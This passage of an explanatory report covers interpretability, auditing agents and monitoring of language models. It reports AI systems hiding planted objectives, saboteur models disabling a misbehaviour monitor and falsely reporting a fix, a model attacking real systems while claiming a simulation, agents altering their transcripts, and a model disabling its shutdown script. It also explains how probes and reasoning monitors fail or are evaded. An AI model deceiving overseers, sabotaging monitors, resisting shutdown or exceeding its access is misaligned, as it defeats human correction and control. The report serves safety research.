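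### How the answers differ from the Whyline's

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself", unlike earlier tools that trained researchers had to interpret. It also warns that the explanations can be wrong and says that Anthropic tries to confirm them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld worry that readers will remember the quoted phrase but not the warning. A regulator might treat an explanation as testimony, or conclude that a model is safe because no explanation mentioned a problem.

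The Whyline also gave answers in its users' terms, but it found them by following a recording of the program's run. Users could misunderstand an answer, but the steps it showed had actually happened. An NLA or an oracle has learned which descriptions tend to go with an activation, and its text is just as fluent when it is wrong. Users can also ask an oracle any question, including one whose answer isn't in the activation, while the Whyline's questions all came from the program's code.

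The difference is greatest for questions about causes, because an NLA describes only what an activation contains at one point. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations could reveal when a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They also cite a study in which NLAs were no better than the conversation alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

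The hospital's doctor can check an explanation's claims about the record by reading the record, but can't check claims about why the model left out the allergy that way. The explanations may still suggest a test. If several describe the penicillin reaction as a childhood illness that is now over, the doctor could add "still allergic" to the record and see whether the allergy appears in the new summary.

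## What happens when non-specialists and AI agents do the auditing?

A doctor using one of these tools could understand everything on the screen, feel more confident about the hospital's model, and still not find out why it leaves out allergies. Understanding, confidence and the ability to find faults need separate tests. Researchers can check understanding with questions about the display, and confidence with ratings. Checking whether people find faults requires models whose faults the researchers already know. Questions and ratings are much easier to collect, but good results on them don't mean anyone would find a fault.

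### Older tools and unknown faults

Even people who build models for a living can trust a tool too much. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied how data scientists used two existing tools, by observing 11 of them at work and surveying 197. One tool fits a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so that people can read the curves. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The paper reports that the data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

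*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) comes closer to testing fault-finding. Some of the models in its user study relied on a spurious signal, a pattern in the training data that is unrelated to the real task. Participants looked at explanations of a model and rated how likely they were to recommend it. No type of explanation led them to clearly reject the faulty models when they didn't know about the signal. Even when they knew, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty models. TCAV measures how much a particular concept matters to a model, but the user has to name the concept first.

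*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown faults. But it scores the explanations without testing whether people notice the clues in them.

### ELIA and KnowThyself

Newer tools try to help by explaining their charts in words. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a website that shows which words in a prompt influenced the answer of the language model OLMo-2, which familiar kind of task the prompt resembles, and how features pass information through the model's layers. A second model takes each chart as input and writes an explanation of it.

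Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had novice or intermediate experience with language models. After using each part of the site, the students answered three multiple-choice questions. Novices got 95% right, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). In the published abstract, they conclude that ELIA "effectively leveled the playing field".

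The result doesn't support that conclusion. If experience made no difference at all, chance would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero in about 23% of such studies. That means the study failed to detect an advantage, not that there was none. With 18 people, only a correlation of about 0.47 or more would have been significant. A standard approximation gives the range of true correlations that fit the data:

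1. Convert the correlation: ½ ln(1.30 / 0.70) = 0.31.
2. Calculate the standard error: 1 / √(18 − 3) = 0.26.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives −0.20 to 0.82.
4. Convert back, which gives a correlation between about −0.2 and 0.7.

The data therefore fit anything from a slight advantage for novices to a large one for experienced users. The questions were also too easy to reveal differences in skill, since novices missed less than half a question out of nine on average. Every group had the written explanations, so nobody knows whether they helped. Students also often relied on the person running the session for context, which a doctor working alone couldn't do.

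The study doesn't show whether ELIA helps people find faults, because nobody had to look for one. The students rated how plausible ELIA's output was, but a false explanation can be plausible. To catch false ones, ELIA extracts the claims from each explanation and checks them against the data behind the chart. Between 87% and 100% of claims passed, depending on the type of explanation. But the model that wrote the explanation also judges its vaguer claims. One claim about what the early layers were doing passed because it matched what early layers generally do, so it might have passed even if it was wrong about that prompt.

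*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaces the charts and menus with a chat. A user uploads a model and asks, for example, "Does my model show gender bias in how it answers questions?" A language model rewrites the question, a router picks a tool by comparing the question with each tool's description, and the same language model explains the result. In the example, the uploaded model's text about men was less positive than its text about women, with a difference of 35.4%.

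This removes the need to write code, but the user may not notice that the router answered this question with an ordinary test of the model's output, without looking inside the model. If a user asks how the model processes the word "she" and doesn't supply a sentence, KnowThyself makes one up, and a different sentence might give a different result. Prasai and colleagues report no user study, so their paper shows that someone can get an answer this way, but not that the person would understand it or find a fault in it.

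### Four teams and a model with a secret

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a much harder test of specialists, in which one group of researchers gave a model a hidden fault and four other teams tried to find it. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited errors in reward models, which imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training.

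The researchers made up 52 reward model errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They used invented documents to teach Claude that the errors were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide its reasons. Claude also exploited the other five, which the researchers took as evidence that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models liked, rather than 47 separate habits.

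The teams didn't know any of this. After a period of open investigation, they learned one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others that shared it. Three of the four teams succeeded. The key step was finding the few training documents that described the errors, because a team could then read the full list or ask the model for it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

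In the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using an SAE. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to the documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well, which weakened the initial impression that the SAE had exposed something the model was hiding.

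The SAE did have an advantage for someone starting from a symptom. If a user wondered why the model had put chocolate in an omelette, searching the training data for the recipe turned up only other recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe were about errors in reward models, and switching these on and off showed that they were part of the reason the model added chocolate. The doctor would also start from a symptom, as Whyline users did.

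The game had only four teams, so it can't show which method is best, and Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from it. The results do suggest that access mattered at least as much as tools. The successful teams were made up of researchers who knew what a reward model was, so we can't use the game to estimate how non-specialists would do.

### Agents in the same game

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent, a language model that can plan and use tools, can start afresh every time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could chat with the faulty model, search its training data and use an SAE. It won 13% of the time, and often stuck to an early idea. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used this game to develop the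 agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their NLAs would help an agent audit a similar model. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that didn't include the invented documents. An agent succeeded if its report showed that the model had learned that its odd habits matched known errors in reward models.

Anthropic reports that without access to training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents that had only other interpretability tools or none. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the reply added chocolate, ran the NLA on the reply and read in the output that this was a known reward model bias. SAEs didn't reliably help, with or without training data. They had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected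 them.

NLAs mainly helped the agents explain something they had already noticed, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. So NLAs would suit the doctor, who has a faulty summary to explain, better than a regulator looking for faults nobody has seen yet.

The NLA also had some advantages that an auditor might lack:

- **It started as a copy of the faulty model.** Its own weights therefore contained some knowledge of the invented documents. A mention of reward models might come partly from those weights and not only from the activation it was describing.
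- **The researchers knew which layer to use.** Earlier work had found a feature for errors in reward models just before the middle of the network. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not reward models.
- **The grading rules changed.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an earlier grader gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a rule to reward it. This seems fair, but it favours the tool they were testing.

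More data didn't always help the agents. Those that could search only the text from the first stage of training did better than those that could search all the training data. The agents with full access assumed that the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there, but the documents that caused it were in the first stage.

### Why a useful tool may not help an agent

Testing a tool on a single faulty model can't show whether it is useful in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They trained each model on either example conversations or documents describing its behaviour, and used one of two methods to train it not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and succeeded if any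 of them was right.

The most successful tools didn't look inside the model. One gives it plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another has it write the user's next message instead of its own. A third, prefilling, supplies the first words of its reply. Each can bring out things the model has learned not to say as an assistant. But they helped only when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent:

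| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

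Tools that read or change activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average. This is discouraging for interpretability, because auditors would most want to look inside the models that hide their faults well.

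Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent achieves with it. They give three reasons for the gap.

Agents often don't use the tools. In two-thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

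Tools can also distract agents. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's reports asked the model roughly a third as many questions as agents without them, and missed faults they would normally have found.

Finally, an agent can have the right clue and fail to recognize what it means. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, the students in Parnin and Orso's study clicked on the faulty line and kept searching.

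In one successful case, a hidden fault made a model sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed particular laws. The agent found the fault in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and two of the tools with a helper model raised this to 15.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their models may also be easier to audit than models with accidental faults, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces. Even so, the results suggest that tool designers should measure how often users find faults, as well as whether the tool's output contains the right clue.

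### A doctor who directs an agent

Non-specialists may not need to use interpretability tools themselves if agents can do it for them. Barez's January 2026 Oxford research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes that domain experts direct agents in ordinary language. Suppose a model advises against surgery, and a general practitioner asks which factors it considered. An agent chooses the tools, and an "investigator" model trained to answer questions about activations reports that the main factors were age and heart condition, but that hair colour also played a part. The doctor replies that hair colour shouldn't matter. The agent then changes the model's weights to remove the influence of hair colour, tests the result and reports back.

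Barez's proposal is still a plan and has no results yet, but its measure of success is the right one. He would test whether experts who are given an explanation catch more planted errors, catch them faster and wrongly reject fewer correct answers than experts who have none. He also warns that experts may say they are satisfied with an explanation that didn't help them.

Directing an agent still takes judgement, as another of Barez's examples shows. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. Barez treats this as an overreaction, which the agent can correct by steering the model to give more weight to the flight and to jet lag. But these symptoms after a long flight can also be signs of a blood clot in the lung, an emergency that neither diagnosis covers. Making the model favour jet lag could make it more dangerous, and because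 Barez wants corrections to be permanent, one doctor's mistake could affect later patients.

The doctor therefore has to know the right answer, not just judge whether the explanation sounds reasonable. The doctor also has to decide whether the agent investigated the intended question. "Why did you leave out the allergy?" could mean "What in this record caused it?" or "Does this happen to other patients?", which need different tests.

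### Checking the agent's work

Barez's simplest check of a correction is to ask the investigator again whether hair colour influences the decision. This is weak evidence if the agent used the same investigator to make the change, because the agent has in effect adjusted the model until the investigator answers no. The model might still use hair colour in a way the investigator can't detect. Barez also proposes tests that avoid this problem, such as trying the corrected model on a variety of patients and checking whether it now relies on something closely related to hair colour instead.

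A doctor can help design such tests without knowing anything about activations. If the agent claims the model relies too much on age, the real cause might instead be the patient's overall risk. Barez suggests comparing a young patient who has many risk factors with an elderly patient who has few. Advice against surgery for only the elderly patient would favor the age explanation, while advice against it for only the young patient would favor the risk explanation. A doctor could write realistic versions of both records in a few minutes.

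Someone also has to read more than the agent's overall report. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which were saboteurs, and got all five right. The agent's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the others got lost among thousands of conversations, many of which contained unrelated bad behaviour. But the agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, so the researcher could find it by reading those with the highest scores.

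That researcher, Sam Bowman, does this kind of work for Anthropic's real audits, so the result doesn't show that a non-specialist could do the same. But some of the evidence was easy to understand. In one conversation, an engineer asked a saboteur to repair a program that monitors AI for misbehaviour. The saboteur made the program's detection functions return empty lists and reported that it had fixed the problem. Many software engineers could have recognised this as sabotage without training in interpretability. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their models to hide what they were doing, though, and a careful saboteur would leave less obvious evidence.

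A regulator also has to decide what it means when an agent finds nothing. Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a hidden fault, and the agent finds 15% of such faults, about the best rate for the NLA agents without training data. It finds 3 and misses 17. Even if it raises no false alarms, it clears 97 models, and 17 of those, or nearly 18%, are faulty. The figure was 20% before the audit, so the regulator learns almost nothing from a clean report. With the 58% success rate of AuditBench's best tool, about one in eleven of the cleared models would still be faulty.

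Before relying on a clean report, the regulator should therefore test the agent on some models with planted faults and some without, and not tell it which are which. For the hospital's model, the planted faults should resemble the one the regulator is worried about, such as leaving out allergies that a record mentions only in passing, because an agent that is good at finding secret political loyalties might still miss omissions like that.

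## Can a model in use be watched from the inside, and who is allowed to look?

An audit covers only what the auditor thought to test. Once the hospital's model is in use, it will process records that nobody anticipated, and its developer may replace it with a new version next month. Software engineers dealt with the same problem by measuring systems while people used them (design move 5) and by agreeing on formats and access (design move 6).

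Watching an AI system in use is called monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Software engineers call a similar property observability. The institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

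The most obvious way to monitor a language model is to have a second one read what it writes, but that text can mislead the second model. In 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during a test. Anthropic later found that its live monitors, which can block an action, would have caught the behaviour, but that a newer kind, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and this misled the newer monitor.

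Models may also write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Both findings are reasons to look at activations as well as text.

### How a probe works

The cheapest tool for this is a probe, the kind of small classifier that beat SAE features at detecting harmful prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They collected harmful and harmless prompts, ran them through Gemini 2.5 Flash and saved the activations from one layer near the middle. The simplest probe multiplies each activation, *x*, by a list of weights, *w*, averages the results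 over all the tokens and adds a fixed number, *b*. A standard function, σ, turns this score into a number *p* between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(average of *w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is −1. A prompt with the activations (1.5, 0.5) and (2, 0.5) gives 2.5 and 3.5, which average 3. Adding *b* leaves 2, so *p* is 0.88. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce this loss, where the label ℓ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one:

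loss = −[ℓ ln *p* + (1 − ℓ) ln(1 − *p*)]

The loss is 0.13 if the prompt is harmful and 2.13 if it is harmless, in which case training will change the probe's weights so that similar prompts score lower. Gemini's own weights stay the same. When someone later sends a prompt, the probe scores it, and software can intervene if the score is above a chosen threshold.

Running a second model of similar ability over every conversation could double the cost of a service. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it uses activations that the first model has to compute anyway. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

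The simple probe fails badly on long prompts. Suppose ten tokens of a 1,000-token prompt contain a harmful request and score 6 each, while the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.93, so the prompt looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues avoided this by averaging over ten tokens at a time and using the highest average, which here is 6. But longer harmless prompts have more chances to produce a high score by accident. Another of their designs, which also relied on peak scores, raised false alarms on 82% of very long harmless prompts.

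These are some of the results for the probe they selected, the simple averaging probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text:

| Kind of error | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
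| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that another model had disguised as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The selected probe roughly matches the language model on simple attacks, but attackers who put in more effort get past it far more often. The best system used the probe to decide clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This system made fewer errors overall than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes of this kind into the public version of Gemini.

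These probes are meant to detect misuse by people. Other developers also monitor for misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the models the company uses internally. Activation probes are the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews what they flag, then automated investigators, and finally people. According to Lindsey, monitors in daily use at Anthropic already draw on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

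Unlike an NLA, a probe is also limited to a property that somebody has chosen and found labelled examples of before training, much as a team using older monitoring software had to guess in advance how its system might fail. The hospital could train a probe to detect drug allergies and raise an alert whenever the probe activates on a record but the summary mentions no allergy. This alert would not catch a summary that left out a pregnancy.

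### Ninety true alerts among ten thousand

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Imagine a service with 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others:

- True alerts: 90% of 100 = 90
- False alarms: 0.1% of 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

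A reviewer would therefore read about 112 conversations to find one harmful one, and ten harmful conversations would never reach the reviewer. If the false alarm rate were 0.7%, as it was for the selected probe on ordinary short prompts, there would be about 70,000 false alarms, and only one alert in 779 would be true.

A language model could check the alerts before a person does. If its errors were independent of the probe's and it had the same 90% detection rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate, it would leave 81 true alerts and about 10 false ones. But the harmless conversations that set off a probe are probably the ones that resemble attacks, and those are hard for language models to classify too. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised false alarms on 14.1% of harmless security questions and missed 8.6% of short attacks. At those rates, 82 true alerts and about 1,400 false ones would remain, so one in 18 would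 be true. A large company could review that many alerts, but a hospital with one engineer could not.

Anthropic faced an extreme version of this problem when it searched its records for cases in which a model had reached the internet during testing. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Without the initial scan, Claude would have had to read more than 50 times as many transcripts.

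### What grouping alerts would add

Microsoft handled its many crash reports by sorting those that probably shared a cause into the same bucket, and a monitoring team could try the same with alerts. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 false alarms come from students on one online security course, who all paste in the same exercises. A reviewer could read 20 of these and dismiss the whole group. That leaves 4,090 alerts, of which one in 45 is true. The team could also add the exercises to the probe's training data as harmless examples, so the next version wouldn't flag them.

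Grouping alerts by account might help even more. If nine attackers each set off ten true alerts, and most innocent users set off only one alert, the attackers would appear near the top of a list of accounts sorted by number of alerts.

But grouping can't recover the ten harmful conversations that raised no alert. Microsoft's programmers started with the biggest bucket of crash reports because it affected the most people, whereas in this example the biggest group is harmless and the worst conversation may be in a group of one. An attacker who copies the wording of the security course would land in the group that the reviewer dismisses.

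The groups would be less reliable too. Windows Error Reporting could group crashes by the exact position of the failing instruction, and a crash is always a failure. An alert has no such position, so software would have to group conversations by similarity of text or activations, and some of those conversations might contain no fault.

### Examining a model after an incident

Developers now examine models after an incident much as engineers study a core dump after a crash, and Anthropic has published a detailed example. The company was testing the hacking skills of several Claude models in exercises with fictional targets. It told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and in four incidents they attacked real systems. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed.

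Mythos 5 had written again and again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this to be what the model believed, and later said that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own statements. To test them, its researchers used four methods:

- They read the model's written reasoning alongside its actions.
- They cut the transcript off at many points and asked the model there whether its actions affected real systems.
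- They applied NLAs, and a lens that measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.
- They edited the transcript and let the model continue, to see whether it would act differently.

The internal evidence hinted that the model had doubts when it called the environment simulated. Its text did so at 234 steps, and at 44 of them (19%) the NLA's explanation indicated that the environment was real. The lens also found signs of words like "probably" slightly more often in these passages, at 11.6% of tokens compared with 8.2% in similar text.

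Anthropic considers these results only weakly suggestive. NLAs confabulate, and it would help to know how often they describe a simulated environment as real. Some explanations of the model's later answers described it as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument at the time, so the NLA may have been describing the text.

The experiments that changed what the model read were more informative. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so at only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also reran the incident with clues that the internet was real, added just before the model committed to its plan. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but went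 ahead as often as before. It gave up the original plan in every rerun only when the researchers inserted a line that plainly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet. Inserting that line resembles setting `i` to 5 in dbx, but it changes the model's input instead of its internal state.

In an examination like this, investigators can recompute a model's activations from its weights and the exact text it processed, so they don't have to save the activations the way a core dump saves a program's memory. But the reading is less certain. In the `dumpcore` example, the debug information established that the pointer was empty, while an NLA's description of an activation is a guess that needs another test.

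Like some dumps, this examination didn't reveal why something went wrong. Anthropic found no single root cause in the training data. For the model that replied in Russian, though, the NLA's explanations led Anthropic to the faulty training examples.

Investigators need access to the model to do any of this. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. But they couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI said was no longer available to its own researchers either. Henry searched their 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability.

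The transcripts were not fully trustworthy, because some agents had tried to alter them. METR found successful small changes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Such changes would also make it less reliable to examine activations, since replaying an altered transcript produces activations for text the model didn't originally process.

### A shared format for agents, but not for activations

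OpenTelemetry, the project that gave programs a common format for logs and traces, is extending it to AI. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover a single call to a model that returns an answer or asks to use a tool. The span's name consists of the operation and the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* do the same for agents, which may make many such calls. If the hospital's summary tool were an agent, its trace might look like this (the names and timings are invented):

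```
span 1  invoke_agent summariser         0–6200 ms
  span 2  chat model-a                 10–1900 ms
  span 3  execute_tool fetch_record  1900–2300 ms
  span 4  chat model-a               2300–6150 ms
```

The engineer can see that the agent fetched the record before it wrote the summary, which rules out one possible cause of a missing allergy. To find out whether the allergy was in the text that reached the model, the engineer also needs the contents of the calls. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that a widely used OpenTelemetry add-on records prompts and answers only if someone turns this on. Leaving it off protects patients' privacy, but the hospital will then have little to examine after a mistake.

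OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by late August.

None of this covers what happens inside the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* cover inputs and outputs, metrics, calls to models and the work of agents, but not activations. The closest field is for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and it records only the length of the list. There seems to be no general standard for activations elsewhere. The shared names in TransformerLens are one library's convention, and they identify where a number came from without explaining what it means.

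A standard for meanings would be much harder to write. The field `http.response.status_code` means the same thing on every web server, but the same direction in two models' activations usually means unrelated things. Even retraining one model can make its old probes unreliable. DWARF handles differences between programs by having each compiler describe its own output. Similarly, a developer could publish a file with each model version, listing the probes and each probe's layer, threshold and error rates on a public test. Auditors could then use the same software on many models, but they would have to trust the developer's probes or test them first.

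Recording every activation would be impractical anyway. If each of the 60,000 activations for the hospital's 1,000-token record has 5,000 two-byte numbers, they take up 600 megabytes, while the record itself takes up about 5 kilobytes. A probe's scores take up very little space, but as with DTrace's summaries, someone who stores only the scores can't ask a new question later.

Activations are also nearly as sensitive as the text they came from, since oracles and NLAs can recover some of that text's content. A hospital that deleted its patients' records but kept the activations computed from them would still hold information about the patients.

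### Who can reach the activations?

Anyone can download a model with open weights and attach hooks or probes to it, but the largest ones need far more computing power than most universities or hospitals have. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded project based at Northeastern University, hosts large open models for researchers. A user writes an experiment on an ordinary laptop with the nnsight library, which sends the instructions to NDIF's servers. The servers run the model, read or change its activations, and send back only the results the user asked for. Many users can share one copy of a model.

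Outsiders have no such access to closed models. A hospital that pays to use one over the internet sends text and gets text back, so its engineer couldn't install the allergy probe even if they knew how to train it. Companies restrict access because someone with the weights could copy the model or remove its safeguards, and an attacker who could see a probe's scores could keep rewording a request until it passed.

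One possible compromise is a service like NDIF's, where an auditor would send experiments to the company's servers and receive results but never the weights. The company would have to prevent auditors from extracting the model through many small requests, and the auditor would need some assurance that the servers run the same model as the public service. Sun's engineers solved a similar problem when they made DTrace safe enough for strangers to use on live servers.

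So far, outside access depends mostly on what companies agree to. Anthropic has signed an agreement that lets METR investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. Both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company's offices, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That could include internal tools, but companies can withdraw access they grant voluntarily.

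The strongest legal powers are in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and to appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The wording doesn't mention activations but seems broad enough to include them. Source code alone would reveal little, since a network's behaviour comes from its weights. The Commission can use Article 92 only to judge whether a provider complies with the law when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate risks on a European scale.

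Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. They are closer to the broad kind that Brundage and colleagues describe, which examines an organisation's records and claims, so an auditor might complete one without running any tool on a model's activations.

Neither law gives the hospital a right to look inside the model it uses. It could try to negotiate that right in its contract, ask the developer to run an allergy probe, or choose an open model and take on the work of running it.

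## Where does the comparison with debugging fail?

Even with complete access to the model, including its weights and training data, the hospital's engineer would be worse off than a programmer with a debugger. The engineer would have no source code and no exact statement of what the model should do. A repair could change other behaviour, and the model might act differently during a test than in normal use.

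### Deciding what counts as a fault

A bug is a departure from what somebody intended. Anyone can check an invoice against the rule the invoicing program should follow, but nobody has written such a rule for a model's summaries of patients' records, which have to leave something out. One doctor might want every recorded allergy included, while another might drop a childhood reaction that a later test ruled out. If the model left out that reaction, an audit could show exactly how that happened, and the two doctors would still disagree about whether anything needed fixing.

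It can be unclear whether a model's behaviour is a fault. Google DeepMind's team met this problem when it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes a test in which the model was solving a series of maths problems and learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Whether the original behaviour was a fault depends on which instruction should have taken priority, and the first prompt didn't specify which.

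Developers now publish guidelines for how their models should behave, which fill part of the gap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, which say it should behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". An auditor can check this by giving the model the same task with and without signs of a test. But general guidelines can't settle which allergies belong in a summary. The hospital could write a narrow rule, such as requiring every entry under the heading "Allergies:" to appear in the summary, and have software check thousands of summaries against it. That rule would miss an allergy that a record mentions only in passing, such as hives after penicillin.

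Some faults are obvious even without a specification. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Another obvious fault is a medical summary that reports no allergies when the patient's record lists one.

Ordinary programs, like neural networks, seldom have complete specifications. People using the Whyline debugger decided for themselves what the program should have done and clicked on whatever looked wrong. Programs and networks therefore differ only in how much of the specification is missing. This difference matters most to a regulator, who has to defend a finding when the vendor replies that the model did what it should.

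### Building models that people can read

Training produces no debug information, so researchers have to infer the names they give to parts of a network. They could avoid some of this guesswork by training networks with fewer connections. In 2025 a group at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron in these weight-sparse models takes input from only a few numbers, rather than the thousands typical of an ordinary layer, so a person can follow the connections.

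One of the group's examples was how the model closes a quoted piece of text in Python code. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. An early layer of the model turned the opening mark into two signals, one showing that a quotation mark was there and the other showing whether it was single or double. A later layer used the first signal to find the mark, then copied the second to the end of the text, where the model produced a matching mark. The researchers could trace the mechanism through a handful of neurons and channels (a channel is a single position in one of the model's lists of numbers).

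Making the weights sparser made the models less capable, and a weight-sparse model needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of equal ability. Larger models offered a better compromise between ability and readability, but the group had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model.

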